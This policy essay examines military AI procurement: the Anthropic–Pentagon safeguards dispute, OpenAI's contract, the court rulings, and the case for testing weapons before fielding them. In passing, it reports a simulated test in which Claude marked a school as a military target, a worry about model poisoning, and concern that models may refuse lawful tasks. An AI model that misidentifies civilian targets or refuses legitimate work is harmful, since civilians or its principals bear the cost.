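A supplier can make its own safeguards a condition of sale. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days (Defense One, 2026). Under such a clause, a company can't forbid any legal use. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and had put its Claude models on classified networks, but it insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

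On 26 February, Amodei (2026) explained the company's position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that today's most advanced AI systems weren't reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would put American troops and civilians at risk. He added that such weapons couldn't be relied on to exercise the judgment that trained soldiers show, and that the guardrails they needed "don't exist today".

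Amodei didn't rule these weapons out forever, and conceded that they might prove critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, but the department hadn't accepted. This supports the idea that better testing could make a supplier more willing to accept such weapons, though nobody can know whether Anthropic would have agreed.

Horowitz told Schneider that Anthropic was probably right about the limits of large language models, the kind of AI behind Claude. But Horowitz called the dispute needless, because the Pentagon wasn't using such models to power autonomous weapons and hadn't been talking about it.

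The testing company Vals reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had marked the Minab school as a military target in 69% of simulated trials, more often than any other model it tested. After that report, Anthropic repeated its view of reliability in November. It called the results unacceptable, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*.

### The Pentagon's case

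Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, led the talks for the Pentagon. He argued that the government, not technology companies, should have the final say over how the military uses AI, according to a person who described the talks to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This argument has force in a democracy because voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but have no such power over a company that refuses to let the military use one. Amodei accepted part of the argument, writing that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

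During three months of negotiation, Michael described scenarios to Anthropic, such as a Chinese hypersonic missile and a drone swarm, and the company offered an exception for each. Michael replied that exceptions don't work because nobody can predict everything the military will use AI for over the next 20 years, SecurityWeek reported. An officer facing a new threat may have no time to ask a supplier for another exception.

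Some defences also need automation. Michael gave Pirate Wires the example of Golden Dome, a proposed missile shield partly in space, which might have 90 seconds to find and shoot down a missile. AI could help it tell a warhead from a decoy. According to Michael, Anthropic was open to this use, so the disagreement was more about who would decide on future uses than about missile defence.

The Pentagon also worried about depending on a product that its maker could change. Michael raised the possibility that a rogue developer might "poison the model" to make it ineffective, according to Fortune (2026). Even without sabotage, a model trained to refuse certain tasks might refuse one that a commander considers lawful and urgent. The military would consider that a failure like any other, and testers would have to look for it.

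In a CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and software for managing battles. Those limits would be much broader than the two exceptions Amodei described. Michael added that the department's suppliers develop weapons, so AI they can't use for that work is a risk to the supply chain.

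These are good reasons for the Pentagon to refuse a contract that gives a supplier a veto. Its critics object mainly to its subsequent decision to stop its other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the department may use the company's models for "all lawful purposes", but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". The contract also cites the testing rules in Directive 3000.09. OpenAI keeps control of its safety software, involves staff with security clearances, and provides the models only through the cloud, not on the weapons themselves.

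OpenAI therefore presents the Pentagon's own safeguards as one reason it can supply the military. But Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", not human control, so it is unclear which weapons the contract's restriction covers. OpenAI also says the contract holds the Pentagon to the rules on autonomous weapons as they stood when it was signed. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, conclude from the published wording and American contract law that this claim appears to be wrong. This matters because President Trump has since ordered a revision of the directive.

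The cloud restriction is more concrete, since a drone that has lost its radio link can't reach a model in a data centre. But a model in the cloud could still pick targets for weapons that still have a connection. To prevent that, OpenAI would have to rely on its monitoring and on the contract's other terms.

### The supply-chain designation in court

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and the department ordered its products removed within 180 days. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the designation covered customers' use of Claude only as a direct part of contracts with the department. Fortune reported that the military was still using Claude in the war with Iran in early March. People kept using it despite the designation because it helped them find targets quickly. By November, Michael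 said that the department no longer used it for "war activities".

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts ruled differently on them. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation made under one of them. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, that law requires a risk of sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and Lin found that openly enforcing contract terms didn't qualify. She also found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it.

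On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product's design or operation, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse tasks was such manipulation. They didn't doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but wrote that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not such a risk under the law, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

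Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court doesn't appear to have decided by early December, so the second designation remains in force.

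The dispute could make other suppliers less willing to set safeguards. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. This pressure might speed adoption in the short term, since companies would have more reason to accept the Pentagon's terms.

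But companies also need their employees' consent. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested the company's work on Project Maven, and Google let the contract lapse. Steckler reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind faced criticism and resignations in 2026 after they signed Pentagon contracts without the guardrails Anthropic had demanded, but doesn't say how many people left or whether their departure delayed any military work.

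## When is more testing worth the delay?

An army that holds a weapon back for six months of tests loses whatever the weapon would have achieved in those months. Testing is worth the delay only if it finds a fault that would have done more harm than the delay does. Supporters of speed and supporters of testing could both accept this, but they disagree about how common and how harmful such faults are, and how soon troops would notice them.

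### The case for speed

When Hegseth announced his changes to weapons buying in November 2025, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," as quoted by Dumbacher, Horowitz and Kahn in *Time to Accept Risk in Defense Acquisitions*. Acquisition risk is the chance of buying something that costs too much or doesn't work properly, and operational risk is the chance of losing battles and lives because troops don't have it. In January 2026 he applied the idea to testing and said the department now treated barriers such as test and evaluation as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

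This argument depends on the assumption that rivals will not wait. Dumbacher and colleagues write that when the United States had an uncontested lead in technology, its worst risks were overspending and buying faster than its forces could absorb, but that its worst risk now is falling behind China. NDTV reported that the revised American targeting doctrine includes a warning that rivals' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A strong rival makes a working weapon more valuable, but it also makes a faulty one more dangerous, because a capable enemy is more likely to find and exploit the fault. And if each side skips tests because it expects the other to, both end up with less reliable weapons.

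People can also die because weapons arrive late. Marines in Iraq asked for better-protected vehicles in February 2005, and by July 2008 homemade bombs accounted for about 75% of casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan. Steckler blames years of delay in supplying mine-resistant vehicles for the deaths of hundreds of soldiers and marines.

The best statistical evidence is more mixed. Rohlfs and Sullivan (2013), in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas US Army Operations*, used restricted military data to study two rounds of vehicle replacement. Replacing light vehicles with medium-armoured ones reduced deaths in infantry units but not in support units. Replacing medium-armoured vehicles with the heaviest type, which includes mine-resistant vehicles, did not appreciably reduce deaths. Gayl disputed the method. Rohlfs and Sullivan replied that they had measured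 each unit's total casualties, not casualties per attack, and that their estimates held up under many specifications. If they are right, waiting for medium armour led to avoidable deaths, but waiting for the heaviest armour led to few. The harm from delaying a weapon therefore depends on how much better it is than what troops already have.

Delay can shrink that advantage too. *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* (Ryan, 2026) quotes Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, as warning in September 2026 that newer technology sometimes surpasses a drone before its procurement cycle is complete.

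Supporters of speed also believe that the military learns faster by using weapons than by testing them. Project Agincourt is the Pentagon's effort to prepare its new Autonomous Warfare Command. In an October 2026 letter, the project's leaders wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems the department buys in quantity and which it cuts, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. This approach is better at finding common, visible faults than rare ones like the Patriot's, and combat reveals a fault only after the fault has caused some harm.

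Hegseth prefers an "85 percent solution" today to a perfect one that never arrives. Whether he is right depends on what is missing. Troops may gladly take a drone with 85% of the range they asked for. But if the weapon lacks the ability to tell a bus from a troop carrier, accepting it raises operational risk as well as acquisition risk. Dumbacher and colleagues, who support most of Hegseth's changes, worry that the department will streamline tests too much and quickly acquire weapons that are no use to the people fighting.

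### The case for modernised testing

Steckler and the two former Pentagon test directors, Schmidt and Guertin, want the Pentagon to keep independent tests but run them faster than it used to.

Schmidt and Guertin's central premise is that serious faults are hard to detect. They say a good demonstration or a glowing report from the contractor can make a weapon look ready, while independent operational tests have repeatedly exposed critical flaws that others missed. A commander who doesn't know about such a flaw may build a whole plan around the weapon, so the flaw can lead to losses much greater than the weapon.

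Weapons that work on their own can fail when used together. If a drone can't connect through a particular network under certain conditions, the sensors and launchers that depend on it may fail too. Tests of the drone alone wouldn't reveal this, and a competition between drones probably wouldn't either.

Schmidt and Guertin also argue that cutting tests can slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on a weapon whose limits they don't know. Steckler expects that units given unready equipment will either not use it or be in greater danger if they do. The evidence for this is thinner than the evidence about hidden faults. West Point cadets trusted a well-tested adviser more, but more testing would not have made helicopter crews want the Shadow drone.

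The weakest premise is that testing can become much faster without becoming less rigorous. Schmidt and Guertin suggest using AI to coordinate automated tests across many laboratories. But they concede that few projects have shown true operational testing with computer models, and that the testing tools need extensive validation. They fear that the Pentagon has cut its human testers before the replacement tools work.

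The two directors know the testing office's record firsthand, but they also have a reason to defend it, and their article relies more on imagined failures than on measured ones. Steckler concedes more than they do, writing that in a war for national survival, fielding a system too late can be as deadly as fielding it too early. Tests by ordinary users may be enough for cheap systems with narrow abilities, in Steckler's view, but more complex systems need closer scrutiny.

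So both camps would let soldiers try a cheap drone early, and the most careful supporters of speed would still test a complicated weapon. The remaining disagreement is largely about quantities, which a simple calculation can make clearer.

### An illustration

The numbers here are invented. Suppose a weapon will be useful for 24 months and yields 10 units of benefit a month. There is a 30% chance that it has a serious defect, which would cause E units of harm a month. Six months of testing would find and fix 80% of such defects, cutting the chance of one from 30% to 6%.

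If the army fields the weapon now without testing it, the expected result is

24(10 − 0.3E) = 240 − 7.2E

If it tests first, it gets only 18 months of use, but with a better weapon:

18(10 − 0.06E) = 180 − 1.08E

If the defect is mild (E = 5), fielding now gives 204 units and testing first gives 174.6. If it is severe (E = 40), fielding now gives −48 and testing first gives 136.8. The two policies are equal when 6.12E = 60, or when E is about 9.8, so testing first is better once a defect would do about as much harm each month as the weapon does good.

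These figures are averages, and the −48 combines two very different outcomes. The weapon has a 70% chance of being free of defects and yielding 240 units, and a 30% chance of having a defect and losing 720. An official who skips the tests will therefore look right 70% of the time, even though skipping them was a bad bet.

The break-even point moves when the assumptions change.

| Change to the illustration | Testing first pays when E is above |
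|---|---|
| None | 9.8 |
| Tests take six weeks instead of six months | 2.6 |
| Tests find only 40% of defects | 15.2 |
| The weapon is out of date after 12 months | 18.5 |
| The benefit is 40 units a month, as in a desperate war | 39.2 |

Brovdi's warning is therefore serious, because an army loses much more from six months of testing when a weapon has a short useful life. But the table also shows how much an army gains from a faster test that is just as good.

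Quick discovery in service changes the result even more. Suppose troops notice the defect and engineers fix it after two months of use. Fielding the weapon now would then cause only two months of harm in the 30% of cases with a defect, so the result is 240 − 0.6E, or 216 units even with E at 40. Testing first, with any remaining defect also fixed after two months, would yield 175.2. This is why armies can test cheap, closely watched systems in use. The Army's tank-hunting drone flies out of contact, so this doesn't apply to it.

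Distrust can reverse the result in favor of testing first. If doubts about an untested weapon led units to use it less than 75% as much as a tested one, testing first would be better even if defects did no harm.

### What the sum leaves out

Adding up expected benefits and harms assumes that later benefits can cancel earlier harm. But fixing a classifier in its third month of service does not undo the deaths it caused in the second. An army might reasonably refuse a weapon with a positive average result if the bad outcome were terrible enough.

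The harm from escalation can't be counted as a monthly cost, because a drone that crosses a border and hits another country's troops could widen a war that continues long after engineers have fixed the software. Steckler also warns that carelessly handing decisions to machines would make governments readier to use force. This could happen even with weapons that pass every test.

The sum also doesn't show who bears the losses. Suppose a defect causes the army losses of 4 units a month, in wasted drones and friendly casualties, and causes civilians losses of another 20. An army that counts only its own losses gets 211.2 from fielding now and 175.7 from testing first, so it skips the tests. If it counts civilian losses too, E is 24, and testing first is better because it yields 154.1, compared with 67.2 from fielding now. Civilians near the fighting have no say in the choice, which is a good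 reason to have E estimated by someone outside the unit that wants the weapon.

Nobody knows in advance that the chance of a defect is 30%. Without some testing, an official can pick a low figure and make almost any weapon look ready.

### The self-driving precedent

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research institute RAND used a similar method for self-driving cars. Their model, described in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), compares early and late introduction in 500 possible futures. In one example, Americans can buy self-driving cars in 2020 that are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the cars become about 90% safer by 2035. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect in 2040. People then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

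Introducing automated cars early saved more lives over the long term in all 500 futures modeled. One main reason is that cars on the road gather experience, which developers can use to improve them. According to *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), the model also accounts for whether owners can upgrade cars they have already bought. Upgrades matter for weapons too, because finding a fault does little good if the army can't update the drones in its depots.

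The comparison with self-driving cars supports the method more than it supports fielding weapons early. The cars in RAND's model were already safer than human drivers when they went on sale, so the question was how much safer they should become. Armies rarely have such a baseline for wrong attacks, so they can't easily show that a new weapon is 10% better. Introducing the cars early saved more lives in the near term in most of the 500 futures, but not all, and a war may end before the long-term gains arrive. The model also didn't include an enemy trying to make the cars crash.

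Kalra didn't recommend selling cars as soon as they beat the average driver. She said that a backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry, and that the right threshold was probably somewhere in between. She also noted that nobody had an accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. RAND disclosed that her spouse ran a company developing autonomous vehicles and said this had not influenced the work.

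### Grading the requirements

The calculation suggests that an army should set its testing requirements according to how many people a fault could kill, whether anyone could stop or undo the harm, what the weapon costs, and how urgently troops need it. The Department of Defense already ties its standard of testing to the consequences of a mistake, but with a graded scheme, programme managers would know what that means for a particular weapon. One version might look like this.

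| Weapon | What a fault could do | Evidence needed before first use | What can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap drone that a pilot flies throughout | Waste a drone while the pilot watches | A safety check and a few days of trials by users | Most other tests |
| Drone that completes an attack on a target the pilot chose | Hit something near the target | Trials with jamming and decoys, with outside observers | Rarer weather and terrain |
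| Ship's gun in automatic mode | Shoot down a friendly aircraft | Trials with friendly aircraft, some with their transponders off, and crew rehearsals | New types of missile |
| Tank-hunting drone out of contact | Kill civilians without anyone noticing | A proven limit on wrong attacks, red-teaming and independent approval | Woods, towns and night, each with its own tests |
| Software that gives targets to many weapons | Repeat one error across all of them | The same, plus tests of the whole chain from data to strike | Nothing that affects which targets it proposes |

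How lethal a weapon is and whether its mistakes can be undone should set the minimum amount of testing. Price should matter less than it often does in this debate. A low price limits what the army loses when a drone fails, but it doesn't reduce the harm to civilians if the drone hits them. Cheap weapons are also cheaper to test. If each of the 299 flights needed to rule out a 1% failure rate destroyed a drone, the losses would be about $300,000 for $1,000 drones and nearly $30 million for $100,000 Switchblades.

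The size of the Pentagon's planned drone purchases strengthens the case for testing. The Army plans to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years, according to Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026). Many of these will presumably need a pilot, but if they all chose their own targets using the same classifier, a single fault could be in every drone. Testing 299 of them would use less than 0.1% of the purchase.

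The more urgently troops need a weapon, the more testing can wait until they have it, but the testing should still be done. A unit about to be overrun has good reason to accept a drone that would stay in storage in peacetime. Even that unit has no good reason to accept a drone that nobody has tested under jamming, because the test takes only days.

In June 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, spent four days in Alaska testing small, long-range attack drones that it hoped to buy in large numbers. *Jammed and confused* (Defense News, 2025) reported that officials wanted to know whether the drones could find and hit targets while someone disrupted their navigation and communications. A short trial like this is good at finding common faults but not rare ones. If jamming defeats a drone on 30% of flights, ten flights have a 97% chance of showing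 it at least once, compared with only about a 10% chance for a fault that appears on 1% of flights.

Competitions can supply the same kind of evidence. Shephard Media's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond* (2026) reports that eight suppliers brought reusable bomber drones to a Pentagon contest in Michigan on 13 November 2026, including one that had built its prototype in two and a half weeks. But a contest ranks drones against each other, so even the best of the eight may not meet a minimum safety standard.

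### Conditional approval and shared test results

An army can cut much of the delay by approving a weapon for some uses while it tests the others, much as the department's counter-drone memorandum allows. The army could first use the tank-hunting drone in open country by day, with a pilot confirming each target the software recommends. The approval could expire after 90 days, or as soon as the software recommends a civilian vehicle as a target.

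Troops would get a useful weapon, and each flight would test the classifier without letting it kill anyone on its own. After 299 flights with no wrong recommendation, the Army would have the same statistical evidence as from 299 flights on a range, but gathered in more realistic conditions. It would still need to check the pilots' judgments against other pictures, because pilots can also mistake a tractor for a tank.

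An interim approval needs an expiry date. Once a unit depends on a weapon, its commanders will resist giving it up, and officials may keep renewing the approval without asking for the missing evidence. If the approval lapses automatically, the people who want the weapon have a reason to finish the tests.

Reusing earlier results also saves time. Suppose the previous version of the drone flew 200 times without a wrong attack. If testers judge those flights half as relevant to the new version, they can count them as 100 and make 199 new flights instead of 299. At ten flights a day, that saves ten working days. The one-half weight is a judgment, so someone outside the programme should set it and record the reasons.

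None of this works if testers can't find the earlier results. The Department of War's January 2026 strategy lets its AI office release data to cleared users and requires anyone who denies the office's data requests to explain why within seven days. Applying these rules to test results could prevent a lot of repeated work. But the department has also classified some of the testing office's formerly unclassified weapons reports, and in August 2026 two members of Congress asked Hegseth to justify the change, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. People with clearances may still be able to read the reports, but small companies and outside researchers without access could repeat mistakes the reports already describe.

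At an event in October 2026, Hegseth asked officials to tell him "which rules can be signed away", Military Times reported. Rules that make one service repeat another's valid test are good candidates. At the same event, the acting Army secretary described plans to give developers more access to test ranges, which would shorten the wait for a test without making the test less rigorous.

### Fielding in stages

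The purchase of the mine-resistant vehicles shows how an army can test and field equipment at the same time. GAO's Michael Sullivan (2009), in *Defense Acquisitions*, told Congress that the Pentagon signed contracts with nine companies and ordered four vehicles from each for initial blast and driving tests. One company couldn't deliver in time and another's vehicles didn't meet the minimum requirements, so the Marine Corps ended both contracts. The rest received larger orders while their vehicles went through harder tests, which eventually included 12,000 miles of driving per vehicle.

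The Pentagon ordered thousands of vehicles before operational testing began. Companies had built 6,935 by March 2008, just over a year after the contracts were awarded. Testers checked crew protection first and left matters such as lightning strikes for later. For the tank-hunting drone, the equivalent would be testing for mistaken attacks first and maximum range later.

Troops got their first usable force of these vehicles about 33 months after the original request, but 21 of those months passed before the Pentagon signed any contract. The vehicles had faults in reliability, handling and safety that engineers had to fix after production. The Pentagon could accept these faults because it had chosen proven technology and kept its requirements simple. GAO's Sullivan also credited the programme's top priority and nearly unlimited money, which few programmes can expect. A new target classifier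 isn't proven technology, and its faults may be harder to repair than a vehicle's.

The earlier example can also cover staged fielding. The table assumes that engineers can fix weapons already in service as soon as the six months of tests end.

| Policy | E = 5 | E = 20 | E = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field everything now, without tests | 204 | 96 | −48 |
| Test first, then field | 174.6 | 158.4 | 136.8 |
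| Field everything now and test alongside | 225.6 | 182.4 | 124.8 |
| Field a tenth while testing | 179.7 | 160.8 | 135.6 |
| Field a tenth, and learn enough from it to fix 90% of defects | 182.4 | 171.6 | 157.2 |

Fielding all the weapons while testing them works best when defects are mild or moderate, and it always beats fielding without tests. Much of the value therefore comes from running the tests, and less from making troops wait for them. Waiting is worthwhile when E is above about 33, because the weapon then does more harm than good on average until the tests are finished. For defects that severe, the best policy is to issue a few weapons and watch them closely, provided that people learn from them.

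That condition is hard to meet. Early deployments can delay testing, as they did with the Fire Scout helicopter. Soldiers may also keep quiet about problems with a weapon their commanders have praised. Steckler proposes anonymous channels for troops to report failing systems. These would be especially useful during a limited first issue, when the army can still change the design before it buys the rest.

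The Pentagon already fields weapons in groups small enough to study this way. It sent more than 1,300 one-way attack drones to Central Command in 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026). If units recorded what each drone aimed at and what it hit, the Pentagon would have much better evidence before it bought hundreds of thousands more.
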